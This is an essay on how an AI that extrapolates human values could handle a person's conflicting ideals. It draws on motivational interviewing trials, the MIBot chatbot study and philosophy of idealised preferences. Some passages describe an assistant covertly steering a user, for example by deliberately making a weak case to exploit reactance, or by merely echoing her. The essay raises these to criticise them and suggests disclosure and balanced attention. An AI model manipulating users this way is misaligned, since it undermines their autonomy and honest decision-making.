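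But the disagreement they describe is mostly about traits and roles. A Korean who thinks it childish to treat her boss and her brother alike may still think a grown woman should decide between the stage and her parents. If being a good daughter is a duty for her rather than one ideal among several, she might think so more firmly than an American would. So the studies support step 1 well for roles, fairly well for self-views, and hardly at all for ideals.

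Step 2 would be doubtful if contradictions made people unhappy everywhere, but Suh's results are evidence against this. Similarly, researchers who followed American and Japanese adults over time found that changes in how people saw themselves were more strongly associated with lower well-being among the Americans. However, Spencer-Rodgers and her colleagues found that a more dialectical outlook helped to explain why their East Asian participants reported lower self-esteem and well-being. When they prompted people to think dialectically, those who did so more also reported being less well adjusted.

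That experiment is hard to interpret because thinking dialectically may have made people feel worse, or it may have reminded them that their lives contain bad things as well as good. People score high on a well-being questionnaire if they accept the cheerful statements and reject the gloomy ones, so a contented person who sees some truth in both will score lower. The scoring may therefore already include the norm against contradiction that the questionnaire is supposed to test.

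There is also a gap between steps 2 and 3. People in one culture can be right about something that people in another get wrong, and Peng and Nisbett say that both of the groups they studied reasoned badly. But an extrapolator is supposed to find out what Mira wants, which is a narrower job than deciding who is right about how to live. If she doesn't regard her division as a fault, an AI that treats it as one misrepresents her, even if her neighbours would agree with the AI.

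An AI would also be imposing a norm if it preserved a Korean user's conflicts because Koreans score high on accepting contradiction. She may be desperate to settle them. And plenty of people in places with low scores would agree with the philosophers who defend ambivalence. The cultural evidence is a good reason not to assume that everyone wants coherence, but it can't replace asking the person.

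### Tolerating a contradiction and wanting to keep it

It is less obvious what to ask Mira. The Dialectical Self Scale measures whether people notice contradictions in themselves and can live with them, but not whether they would mind losing them. Mira might only tolerate her conflict, saying that she has always been pulled both ways and has got used to it, and be relieved if it ended. Or she might endorse it, saying that a person who felt only one of these pulls would be missing something and that she doesn't want to become that person.

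This difference matters for CEV's clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which gives people a say in which of their desires count. If Mira endorses her conflict, the clause seems to forbid the AI from weakening either ideal just to make her consistent. The clause about being more the person she wishes she were supports the same conclusion, because that person still cares about both ideals. If she only tolerates the conflict, neither clause protects it.

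The clause doesn't specify when the AI should consult Mira. If it first imagines a more consistent Mira and then asks that version of her whether she approves, she probably will, just as the patient of Rawls's psychiatrist would approve of her new beliefs. So the AI would have to ask before making any change that could decide the answer.

Mira's present answer could still rest on a mistake, such as the belief that she would stop loving her parents if she stopped being torn. In Frankfurt's example, a man disowns his spite but still feels it, which suggests that settling a conflict needn't remove the feelings on either side. Once Mira saw this, she might no longer want to stay torn. An AI can give its imagined Mira this kind of information without aiming to make her consistent. If she learned everything relevant and still wanted both ideals, that would be a fair test showing that her wish doesn't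 rest on such a mistake.

People who expect to keep changing raise a further problem. Mira might accept her contradictions partly because she sees her current ideals as a temporary stage. She could then object to an AI extrapolating them fifty years ahead, even if it carefully preserved the balance between them. The clause would seem to give her a say in that too.

Even if Mira kept both ideals, her wishes could count for less when the AI combined them with everyone else's. If the AI treated her refusal to choose as muddle, CEV would give her wishes less weight than those of someone who had only ever wanted to play the violin. To avoid that, the AI would have to record that she clearly and strongly wants two things, not that she has no clear wish.

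## Motivational interviewing as a model for AI assistants

If an AI has to ask Mira what she wants, the way it asks may affect her answer. Counsellors often face this problem, because many of their clients are ambivalent about drinking or smoking. *Motivational interviewing* is a way of talking to such clients that the psychologist William Miller described in 1983 and later developed with Stephen Rollnick. It was designed to help people change, but research on it has also taught counsellors how to avoid influencing a client's choice.

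### How the method works

Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *Motivational Interviewing*, the fourth edition of their textbook, divide the counsellor's work into four tasks, each with its own question:

- *Engaging* ("Can we walk together?") means building a relationship.
- *Focusing* ("Where are we going?") means agreeing on a goal.
- *Evoking* ("Why would you go there?") means drawing out the person's own reasons for pursuing it.
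- *Planning* ("How will you get there?") means working out the steps.

The book's opening chapter, *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, compares the counsellor to a guide whom a traveller hires abroad. The guide doesn't decide where the traveller should go, but doesn't just follow the traveller either.

Counsellors who use motivational interviewing rely on open questions, which invite more than a yes or no, and on *reflections*, statements that restate what the client has said. *Understanding and Applying Motivational Interviewing for Psychological Problems* (Lundahl and Burke, 2025) gives the example of a man on a court-ordered programme who isn't sure he can do everything it requires. A simple reflection would be that he is unsure he can get it all done. A complex reflection adds a guess about what he hasn't said, such as that he feels overwhelmed.

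*Change talk* is anything a client says in favour of changing, and *sustain talk* is anything the client says against it. A drinker may express both in one sentence by saying that part of him wants to cut down and part of him likes how drinking makes him feel.

If the counsellor argues for change, the client tends to argue against it. Lundahl and Burke compare this to pressing your palm against someone else's, which makes most people push back. An ambivalent person already knows the arguments on both sides, so when the counsellor takes one side, the client is left to argue the other. According to Miller and Rollnick, telling people they can't do something tends to make them want to reassert their freedom, whereas acknowledging that the choice is theirs often makes them less defensive.

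Clients can talk themselves into a choice by arguing for it. Miller (2012) says in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* that people who argue for a position on something important to them tend to move towards it, as long as nobody has obviously pressed them to do so. So if an assistant urged Mira to take the contract in Vienna, she might answer with reasons to stay and become more inclined to stay. An assistant that secretly aimed to keep her at home could exploit this by deliberately making a weak case for Vienna.

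### When there is no agreed direction

A statement counts as "change talk" or "sustain talk" only relative to a goal, which for a smoker is usually to quit. Mira's reasons for performing abroad (P) are change talk if her goal is to leave and sustain talk if her goal is to settle at home with her family (F). Because she lives near home and the contract is new, an assistant trained on counselling transcripts might treat leaving as the change and her love of home as an obstacle, although nothing in her ideals would justify that.

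The 2023 edition of the textbook extends the method from changing habits to personal growth, and includes the question Mira faces, "What do you want to be and do in the long run?" Lundahl and Burke mention a parent who wants both to work full-time and to stay at home with young children. But their advice is mainly about strengthening people's motivation to do what is healthy, which doesn't help someone choose between two healthy options.

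Miller thinks counsellors should decide deliberately whether to favour a direction. He calls the choice to stay neutral *equipoise*. He would stay neutral with a client who can't decide whether to have children, because he thinks the decision is none of his business. He would steer a man who injects a mixture of heroin and methamphetamine, and would feel more urgency about a soldier who plays Russian roulette. For cases in between, he borrows the "waitress test" from his colleague Terri Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day on her feet and whose taxes help to pay the counsellor's salary, and asks whether she would be happy for the counsellor to have no opinion.

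She would probably be happy for a counsellor to stay neutral about Mira's career. She might be less happy with neutrality if Mira's parents would have nobody to look after them. In that case, an assistant could encourage Mira to arrange care for them while staying neutral about whether she should provide it herself.

Counsellors can steer a client without meaning to. Carl Rogers, who founded client-centred therapy, believed that he let his clients set the direction. But in 1966 Charles Truax analysed transcripts of Rogers's sessions and found that he responded differently to different kinds of statement, although Rogers denied it. Miller concludes that a neutral counsellor has to give both sides balanced attention in every question, reflection, word of praise and summary. He and Rollnick provisionally decided that such counselling isn't motivational interviewing, because it isn't directed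 towards a goal.

### One remark and several replies

Suppose Mira tells an assistant that she would always wonder about Vienna if she turned it down, but that her father can't manage the stairs any more and she wants to be there for him. Here are some possible replies.

| Reply | Type | How it might tilt her choice |
|---|---|---|
| "You'd always wonder what you could have become." | One-sided reflection | Towards P, because it leaves out her father and makes Vienna sound grander than she did |
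| "You want to be there while he needs you." | One-sided reflection | Towards F, because it leaves out Vienna |
| "You want to be with your father, and you'd always wonder about Vienna." | Double-sided reflection | Slightly towards P, because Vienna comes last |
| "You'd always wonder about Vienna, and you want to be with your father." | Double-sided reflection | Slightly towards F, because her father comes last |
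| "You've worked for this since you were a child." | Praise | Towards P, though it sounds merely kind |
| "What would an ordinary week be like in each place?" | Open question | Neither way, if the assistant follows up both answers equally |

A counsellor who favoured P would use the first reply, ask what excites Mira about the orchestra, and reflect each reason she gave for leaving. Ten minutes later, the counsellor could truthfully summarise half a dozen reasons to leave, all in Mira's own words. Mira might not notice that the counsellor had never asked about the kitchen table at home. A neutral counsellor would explore and summarise both lives, then ask Mira what she made of them.

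Clients may be more likely to carry on with whichever side of a double-sided reflection they hear last. Lundahl and Burke therefore advise counsellors to put the healthier option second, though they present this as clinical wisdom and suggest that readers try it out. If they are right, no single double-sided reflection is neutral. An assistant could alternate the order, or ask Mira which life she wants to talk about first.

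Equal time doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Mira has had more practice explaining her ambition than her love of home, so even if a conversation gave each ideal fifteen minutes, she might still make a stronger case for the stage.

### Why listing pros and cons can weaken commitment

For neutral counselling, Miller recommends the *decisional balance*, in which the client explores the advantages and disadvantages of each option with equal care. Benjamin Franklin described an early version in a letter to Joseph Priestley in 1772. He divided a sheet of paper into two columns, spent several days filling them in, and then struck out reasons of equal weight on opposite sides. He thought hard choices perplex us because different reasons occur to us at different times. This partly explains Mira's difficulty, but striking out reasons wouldn't help her much, because she has no common measure for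 concerts and Sunday lunches.

A decisional balance, in which clients weigh the pros and cons of changing, can backfire when a counsellor wants to promote change. In a trial with 509 heavy-drinking students, Carey and colleagues (2006) found that motivational interviewing reduced drinking, but did no better than the control condition when they added a decisional balance. They suspected that the exercise had reminded students of what they enjoyed about drinking. Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) found in experiments that considering both sides made people less committed to a goal if they were still deliberating about it, but more committed if they had already decided, apparently because they defended their decision by playing up its advantages.

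The likely explanation for the undecided is that going evenly through reasons that are already roughly balanced gives no push in either direction and may bring neglected objections to mind. For a drinker who needs to stop, that is a reason to avoid the exercise. But Mira hasn't committed to either life. If listing the reasons makes her realize she had been forgetting one of those lives, weaker enthusiasm for the other may be an improvement.

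The findings about people who have already decided pose a harder problem for an assistant. If it asks Mira to list pros and cons the day after she signs the contract, she may become surer of Vienna without learning anything new about it. The assistant would then be wrong to take her greater confidence as a sign that she had chosen well, because its own question caused it.

### What the trials found

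Miller and Rollnick count more than 2,000 controlled trials involving motivational interviewing. Lundahl and Burke cite a 2010 meta-analysis, which they both worked on, as showing a 10 to 15 per cent advantage over comparison treatments. Later reviews are less encouraging. The largest considered here, Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023), combined 93 randomised trials with a total of 22,776 participants. The table gives the reduction in substance use in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. Bold marks results whose 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero.

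| Compared with | Straight afterwards | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | **0.48** | **0.20** | **0.12** | 0.12 |
| Usual treatment | **−0.14** | 0.07 | **0.12** | 0.06 |
| Assessment and feedback | Not measured | 0.09 | **0.24** | **0.24** |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

An effect of 0.12 means that roughly 55 per cent of people who had the counselling would do better than the average person who didn't. Against other active treatments, the method showed no clear advantage at any point. The largest effect, 0.48, comes from only six studies, and about 75 per cent of the variation between their results seems to reflect real differences rather than chance. The 2011 version of the review, *Motivational interviewing for substance abuse*, put the same effect at 0.79. Cochrane judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk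 of bias in at least one respect. Kavirajan (2024), in *What are the effects of motivational interviewing (MI) on reducing substance use*, describes the benefit as inconsistent and at best small.

Results also vary between groups of people. *Motivational interviewing for substance use among adults in low- and middle-income countries* (Adams, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found improvements in six of 11 studies. *The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use* pooled three studies of homeless people and found an average reduction of 0.27 standard deviations. But its prediction interval, which estimates what a new study might find, ran from a reduction of about 2 to an increase of about 1.5.

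Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people to quit smoking?* (2019) covered 37 trials with more than 15,000 smokers. People who had motivational interviewing were 0.84 times as likely to quit as those who had no treatment, and 1.24 times as likely as those who had another kind of support. Both confidence intervals included 1, which would mean no effect. Longer counselling seemed to work better than shorter, with a ratio of 1.23, but the ratio fell to 1.00 when the reviewers left out three studies at risk of bias.

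There is better evidence that the direction of the conversation matters. In *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, Miller and Rose proposed that the method has a relational component, mainly empathy, and a technical one, drawing out change talk. Lundahl and Burke report that clients who produce more change talk are more likely to change. That could be because the clients who are most ready to change talk about it most. But in a trial that Sellman and colleagues ran in New Zealand, people with alcohol dependence received their usual treatment alone, with motivational interviewing, or with a sympathetic therapy that favoured no direction. After six months, the motivational interviewing group had lower rates of heavy drinking, while the sympathetic therapy group did no better than people who had only the usual treatment.

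The findings of Cochrane's 2023 review fit this theory less well. If the method works by strengthening motivation, it should make people readier to change, but the review found no clear difference in readiness in any comparison where it was measured. This evidence was of low or very low certainty, so it doesn't refute the theory.

These trials are weak evidence of how well the method would help Mira. They count it as success when people drink or smoke less, which is what the counsellor wants. If Mira moved towards the life a counsellor favoured, that would show how far the counsellor had influenced her. It would be better to measure whether she understood both lives and was content with how she had decided, but only one study in Cochrane's smoking review reported mental health or quality of life. The method's small average effects are only partly reassuring. A slightly more motivated smoker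 may well go on smoking, because quitting is hard, but Mira only has to sign a contract, so a small push at the right moment could be enough.

### A chatbot for smokers

Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested a language model as a counsellor in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*. Their chatbot, MIBot, is a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with detailed instructions, which engineers and experienced clinicians revised together. Early versions talked too much, assumed things about how much the client smoked, and moved on to planning too soon. Under the final instructions, the model waits to start planning until the client is producing less sustain talk. That is sensible for smokers, but with Mira the model might never start planning, or might start whenever she happened not to mention one of her ideals.

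The participants were 106 paid volunteers who smoked at least five cigarettes a day. Ali and colleagues selected them from 159 people, mostly because they had little confidence they could quit. Each had one conversation with MIBot, typically lasting 19 minutes.

A week later, the participants' confidence had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. There was no control group, and some of that rise may have nothing to do with MIBot, because people chosen for unusually low scores tend to score higher the next time anyway.

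An automated rating system judged 98 per cent of the chatbot's utterances to be consistent with motivational interviewing, a higher share than for human counsellors. Participants gave the chatbot good scores for empathy, though lower than human clinicians typically receive.

After a week, the researchers asked participants whether they had tried to quit or changed their smoking habits, but their main measure was confidence. Earlier research found that confidence predicts quitting, but being confident isn't the same as quitting, and a week is much shorter than the six months that Cochrane required of smoking trials.

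MIBot also has a second model that checks each reply before the client sees it and rejects anything that might encourage harm, such as a suggestion to smoke. The same check wouldn't work for Mira, because neither "go" nor "stay" is a harmful suggestion. A checker for neutral counselling would have to review whole conversations and count how often the assistant followed up each side.

### Agreeing, steering and going on for ever

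Ali and colleagues measured confidence, perceived empathy, fidelity to the method and the clients' change talk. None of these measures would show whether a chatbot merely agrees with people. This is hard to detect because a good reflection and an empty echo can use the same words. If Mira talks to an assistant after a wonderful rehearsal on Monday and again after a sad phone call on Thursday, it could accurately reflect what she said both times and leave her feeling that it had confirmed two opposite decisions. A counsellor who remembered Monday's conversation would mention it on Thursday. An assistant with memory could do the same, but it would have to choose which of her earlier remarks to bring up.

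The measure of change talk has a different problem. Ali and colleagues treat a high share of change talk as a sign that the conversation went well. An assistant trained to raise that share would be trained to steer Mira towards whichever life it took to be the change. Miller and Rollnick say that people can sense clever manipulation, at least unconsciously, and they insist that counsellors put the client's interests first. But Miller also warns that a counsellor can tip a choice without either person noticing. It seems safer to design assistants on the assumption that such influence can go unnoticed. An assistant could reduce the danger by telling Mira at the start whether it favours a direction, and by showing her afterwards how much of the conversation it spent on each life. InnerPond at least made both sides visible by letting people watch their inner voices argue.

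A single conversation with a follow-up a week later can't reveal whether people come to depend on a chatbot. In their early research, Miller and Rollnick were surprised to find that clients who had overcome their reluctance often changed without further help. But Mira may never overcome her ambivalence, and she could talk to an assistant about it every night. Lundahl and Burke warn that counselling without direction can turn into the circular conversation the client was already having. A neutral assistant could still help her focus by agreeing with her on a goal that favours neither life, such as deciding before the orchestra's offer runs out. It could also ask her in advance when she would like it to stop raising the subject.

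## Whether a person's idealised selves would agree

However carefully an assistant questions Mira, she can only answer from what she already knows and has thought about. Value extrapolation is more ambitious, because it looks for the answer she would give after learning far more and thinking for years. One might hope that by then she would no longer be torn:

1. Mira is torn because she lacks information or has reasoned badly.
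2. Idealising her supplies the information and corrects the reasoning.
3. So her idealised self isn't torn, and wants one life more than the others.
4. An AI that works out which life this is has settled her conflict.

Philosophers have argued about this hope for decades, mostly in debates about what makes a life good for someone. On a *full-information account*, what is good for you is roughly what you would want for yourself if you fully understood your situation and the lives open to you. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives an example much like Fred's box, of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know they are incompatible. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains why people still want to tie her good to her desires. If her good had nothing to do with what moves her, it would be hard to see why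 she should care about it.

Premise 1 is true of some of Mira's conflicts. She thinks she can't go on a six-week tour because her father can't manage the stairs. If a stairlift would keep him safe, that conflict disappears once she finds out. More information doesn't resolve other conflicts, such as whether to be ashamed of not answering the phone before a concert.

Information can also create a conflict. Suppose Mira practises before breakfast and believes her father likes waking up to it. In fact he sleeps badly and has been too kind to tell her. When she learns this, her practice conflicts with her care for him.

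### Can one mind compare all her lives?

Premise 2 requires an idealised Mira who understands performing abroad (P) and going home to her family (F) well enough to compare them. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that this approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of his argument by the writer Gwern, starts from the idea that some of what matters about a life can be learned only by living it. On this view, the idealised Mira would somehow have to live both lives.

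If she lived the two lives one after the other and remembered everything, she would come to F as a retired soloist, and it wouldn't feel the way it would to a woman who had never left home. Reversing the order would distort P instead. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would meet each one fresh, but she would judge it with the outlook she had acquired while living it, and her two verdicts might contradict each other.

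Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), has a deeper worry that the limits idealisation removes help to shape how we value things. Mira cares about a free evening partly because she has so few, and it is unclear what a free evening would mean to someone who had lived through every possible one.

In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) makes two further objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One is that the adviser may not care about the same things as the person. For example, an adviser has to empathise with a person's friends to understand how much she hurts them by pointing out their faults. If the person herself has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate dessert because an imaginary version of her craves it.

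Rosati's other objection is that the adviser may be impossible. Unlike choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness also means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate either life fully, you already have to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Mira faces much the same difficulty, since the hunger to excel that makes a week of practice thrilling would make a week of nursing feel like waiting.

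### Reliable comparison without living every life

Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments don't apply to accounts that define full information more modestly, such as everything the person is *capable* of knowing. An adviser of that kind would still be recognisably Mira. But the more modest the idealisation, the less reason there is to expect it to end a conflict she has thought about since childhood.

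A stronger reply is that an adviser only needs to compare lives reliably, not to experience them all. *Against utilitarianism* collects several versions of this reply. Anton Tupa argued in 2006 that knowing what an experience is like isn't the same as evaluating it, so an adviser could assess a life without adopting its point of view. In the same year, Stephen Campbell asked only that the ranking be accurate, not perfectly precise. Gwern adds that if a single possible error disqualified an adviser, every ethical theory would fail, because for any agent, one can construct a case in which it might err.

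One commenter on Gwern's post compares Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, with Bob, who spends it being attacked by angry baboons. Alice's day is clearly better. Another commenter replies that this proves little, because we can tell that some computer programs will eventually stop, even though Alan Turing proved that no general method for doing so works for every program.

Both comments seem right. An idealised Mira could confidently reject a life at home in a damp house with parents who barely speak to her, even if she had never lived it. But neither P nor F is plainly better than the other, unlike with Alice's day and Bob's, so a ranking that is only roughly accurate may not settle which is better for her.

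David Enoch, in a passage quoted under *Against utilitarianism*, compares idealising to charging the battery of a watch. Charging the battery makes the watch more reliable, which matters because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, any reading would be right, and a flat battery wouldn't matter. An adviser who predicts how often Mira would play or how tired she would be has an independent fact to get right. But on a full-information account, there is no fact about which ideal should come first until the adviser prefers one.

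### Greenie and her many ideal selves

Even if these difficulties can be overcome and a fully informed Mira is possible, there may be more than one of her. The philosopher A. Horne argues in "Too Many Cooks" (2022) that idealisation both removes options and adds them. Someone who longs to be a famous athlete may lose the desire on discovering how dull the training is and how unpleasant it is to live in public. But someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit, and would love it, would gain a reason to try one when she learned about it. The same is true of careers, so a person who learns about everything she might love could end up with more lives to choose from.

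Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, interesting work and close relationships, and wants very strongly to protect the environment. She could become a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology. She could also become an eco-terrorist, with devoted comrades and an overwhelming sense of purpose. Some philosophers would exclude that life as wrong, regardless of what Greenie wants. A theory that relies only on her informed desires can't exclude it so easily.

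If a single idealised Greenie can understand all these lives, she may find several of them equally attractive and have no way to choose. Otherwise, Greenie has several idealised selves, each fully informed and coherent, and they disagree. The eco-terrorist despises the conservationist's comfortable job, and the conservationist is horrified by the eco-terrorist's violence.

For Mira, the first possibility is that her idealised self feels the full appeal of both lives and is still torn between them. (The lives needn't be exactly equal for this, since they could be on a par.) The second is that she has two idealised selves, an artist and a daughter, who each think the other has missed something.

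Horne invented Greenie, so the example can't establish how often idealised selves would disagree. Fred's idealised selves would probably agree about the diamond, and perhaps about Steve. But the argument does show that being better informed doesn't guarantee a single answer, and it applies to people like Mira, for whom the hope of a single answer mattered most.

One could break the tie by trusting the idealised self who is most like the actual person. Horne objects that nobody knows how to measure the likeness. It might depend on how many of the person's values each self keeps, how strong those values are, or how long the person has held them. People also idealise because their present selves are often mistaken, so resembling the present self is a doubtful reason to trust an idealised one. Horne also considers letting the idealised selves vote, but thinks the result might not motivate the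 actual person. An option could win because different selves supported it for incompatible reasons.

### Letting the actual self choose a trustee

Horne's own proposal is that the actual person should choose among her idealised selves. If Mira could see them all, she would decide which one to entrust with authority over her life. On this view, she has reason to do whatever that self would want her to do. The chosen self acts like a trustee who uses her own judgement about Mira's interests, rather than a delegate who carries out Mira's current wishes. Horne thinks people already do something similar when they pick a role model, or turn down a high-powered job because they don't want to become the person who would succeed in it.

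One objection is that letting the actual Mira choose defeats the purpose of idealising, since she was to be replaced by a better version of herself precisely because she is poorly informed and sometimes weak-willed. Horne replies that Mira chooses only among candidates who are already informed and coherent, like a patient choosing between treatments that her doctors have all approved.

This is a good reply if Mira understands the candidates, but Horne admits that nobody could really survey them all. To appreciate every candidate from the inside, Mira would need the sort of mind that Rosati thinks impossible. Without that appreciation, she might choose the idealised artist because of the applause.

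Horne's solution also requires a definite answer to which self Mira would choose. Horne accepts that if this choice were indeterminate too, the original problem would remain. This is a serious limitation in Mira's case, because asking her which ideal self to trust is very nearly asking her who she wants to become, and she is torn about that.

She could still make up her mind, and Horne's account of what happens afterwards is sensible. If Mira chooses the artist in January, her idealised selves in March will be improved versions of a woman who has made that commitment and perhaps signed a contract. They will no longer include the daughter she turned down. They may include a new version of the daughter, but only if that version still recommends going home after taking into account the broken commitment and what Mira would lose by switching.

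### Who picks the procedure?

The argument so far has assumed that everyone knows how to idealise a person. Joe Carlsmith questioned this in a 2021 essay on *idealising subjectivism*, the view that things are valuable for you because an idealised version of you would value them. He had been inclined to accept the view.

Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in a special slot. An engineer could make Clippy cleverer and check that the slot hadn't changed. Mira has no such slot, and her values are mixed up with her habits, beliefs and moods. They become definite only through idealisation, so there is nothing fixed that could show whether a procedure has improved her or replaced her.

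He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do this to her might call it brainwashing. But full information seems to require reading it, and afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. Mira could face the same problem with a great violinist's memoir that convinces every reader that families are a distraction.

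Carlsmith looks for something that could pick out the right procedure and finds a problem with each candidate.

| What picks the procedure | Problem | How it arises for Mira |
|---|---|---|
| The facts alone | Facts don't determine how to weigh one value against another | She knows what both lives are like and still can't rank them |
| Her actual attitudes | She may be divided about procedures too, and her views about them would become immune from error | As an artist she trusts ambition, and as a daughter she trusts guilt |
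| Her idealised attitudes | This is circular, because one has to idealise her first | The idealised artist approves of whatever produced her |

Accepting any procedure that approves of itself doesn't escape the circle, because a Mira brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve as readily as the patient of Rawls's psychiatrist. Adding more checks doesn't help much either. If ten copies of her spent a thousand years examining each step, one could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or who was examining the copies.

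Carlsmith allows that the various procedures might agree, or that their disagreements might not matter much. He is confident that hardly any of his possible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. Similarly, nearly every idealised Mira would presumably warn her against drifting into an office job that serves neither of her ideals. Such agreement is useful, but it doesn't help her choose between P and F.

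### How the order of the steps can decide

One reader commented under Carlsmith's essay that idealisation is a useful guide if it proceeds by small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. The reader added that a human being isn't a single coherent entity, so different procedures could balance someone's conflicting desires or ways of being differently. In groups, early steps can change who has power over the later ones.

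A made-up example shows how this could happen within Mira. Suppose each of her ideals starts with a strength of 10, and the AI takes four steps. In one, she learns vividly what the stage would be like, which adds 2 to the artist's strength. In another, she learns vividly what life at home would be like, which adds 2 to the daughter's. In the other two, she *tidies up* her values by looking at the weaker ideal from the standpoint of the stronger and halving the weaker one's strength. If the two are equally strong, tidying changes nothing. The table gives the artist's strength first.

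| Order of steps | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage, tidy, home, tidy | 12, 10 | 12, 5 | 12, 7 | 12, 3.5 | P |
| Home, tidy, stage, tidy | 10, 12 | 5, 12 | 7, 12 | 3.5, 12 | F |
| Stage, home, tidy, tidy | 12, 10 | 12, 12 | 12, 12 | 12, 12 | Still torn |

Mira learns the same things and follows the same rules each time. In the first row, she already sees home through the artist's eyes when she learns about it, so what she learns makes no difference. She would also approve of every step, so requiring her approval at each one wouldn't reveal the problem.

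Having the AI supply all the information before it tidies anything would help, but it wouldn't make the result safe. If learning about home added only 1 point instead of 2, the strengths would be 12 and 11 before any tidying. Two rounds of tidying would then reduce the daughter ideal to 2.75, making a slight difference look like a decisive preference. Learning and tidying may also be hard to separate, because a person who vividly imagines thirty years on stage may start to reinterpret her childhood before anyone asks her to.

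The formula for CEV also doesn't specify the order in which an AI should apply its clauses. Mira may react differently to news of how her parents are managing if the AI first makes her more like the artist she wishes she were.

### Advisers instead of authorities

Carlsmith's last complaint is about passivity. Suppose that Mira should do whatever she would do with full information, and that she now has it. She can't decide by asking what a fully informed Mira would do, because she is the fully informed Mira and hasn't decided yet. At some point, a version of her has to choose without trying to match a choice someone else has already made.

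Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and can treat their idealised selves as advisers whom they are free to ignore. When a friend worried that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and whatever had produced it.

This gives Mira back the decision but leaves open how much advice she should take before making it. She may not know about the stairlift if she chooses too early, but if she waits until the procedure has finished, she may no longer be able to imagine choosing otherwise. Another comment under the essay suggests that the answer depends on how sure she already is. People with few settled values have little to lose by deferring to a long process of reflection, whereas people with firm convictions could lose something they think worth fighting for.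 Mira is unsure how her ideals rank but hardly doubts either of them, so a procedure that left her with only one could take away something she was sure of.

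## Settle, preserve or leave open: rules for an extrapolator

Suppose an AI has extrapolated Mira's wishes as carefully as anyone could, and some of her idealised selves still choose performing abroad (P) while others choose going home to her family (F). The AI then needs a rule for handling the disagreement. It could settle her conflict, preserve it or leave it open, and its output depends on which rule it follows.

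| Rule | What the AI outputs | What it does about P and F |
|---|---|---|
| Settle | One ranking of her possible lives | Promotes whichever life ranks higher |
| Preserve | Both ideals, as a lasting part of who she is | Helps with the life she chooses, and keeps room in it for the other ideal |
| Leave open | Every ranking that her values allow | Acts only where all these rankings agree |

The last two rules are easy to confuse because neither ranks P against F. They have different implications if Mira goes to Vienna and slowly stops thinking about home. An AI that preserves her ideals has some reason to remind her of her parents, while one that leaves the question open was only waiting for her to decide and can treat the matter as closed.

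### Armstrong's way of settling

An AI that acts for Mira has to make choices constantly, and a single ranking would keep them consistent. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed a detailed way of building such a ranking in 2019, also has a longer-term reason for wanting one. He expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and thinks it is safer to construct something stable on purpose than to let unstable preferences drift until they happen to stop. He would give each person a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI would do most of the work of inferring what people want, while its designers would supply the assumptions and the method of synthesis.

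For Mira, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The AI looks in her mind for *partial preferences*. Each compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being at her father's birthday or missing it, and has a weight that reflects how strongly she feels. Armstrong looks inside the mind because behaviour alone can't establish what someone wants.
2. To find preferences she isn't currently thinking about, the AI considers how she would answer short hypothetical questions. Long or unusual ones might create preferences instead of revealing them.
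3. It sorts the results into preferences about the world, preferences about her own identity, and *meta-preferences*, which are about what preferences to have.
4. It groups similar preferences, extends them to situations she has never considered, puts them on a common scale and adds them up by weight.
5. Her meta-preferences raise or lower those weights. If she wished she were less competitive, her desire for applause would count for less. But a faint wish of this kind needn't override a strong love.
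6. Her views about the method itself, such as that simpler values should count for more, can change how the AI combines the rest.

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences and ends with a single utility function. The exercise also suggested that there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. The example helps show that one can carry out the procedure, but a toy agent has no life against which to check the resulting utility function.

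Armstrong says that the procedure constructs the finished ranking rather than finding it in Mira's head, and he hopes that different reasonable choices of method will all avoid disaster. They probably would all keep her out of the office job that serves neither ideal, but they could easily give different results for P and F. Armstrong suggests that identity preferences might need a *smooth minimum* instead of a sum, so that the total depends mostly on the least satisfied preference. Suppose P scores 10 by the artist's ideal and 0 by the carer's, F scores the reverse, and teaching near home (T) scores 3 by each. Adding the scores gives P and F 10 each and T 6, so a slight meta-preference could break the tie and decide Mira's next thirty years. Taking the lower score gives T 3 and the others 0, which selects T even though it scores poorly by both ideals.

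Armstrong thinks such conflicts are rarer than they look, because people can usually find a compromise. An altruist with murderous urges, for example, could do charity work and use violent online games as an outlet for the urges. Mira has no such outlet, because whichever ideal she adopted, she would disapprove of the motives that the other requires.

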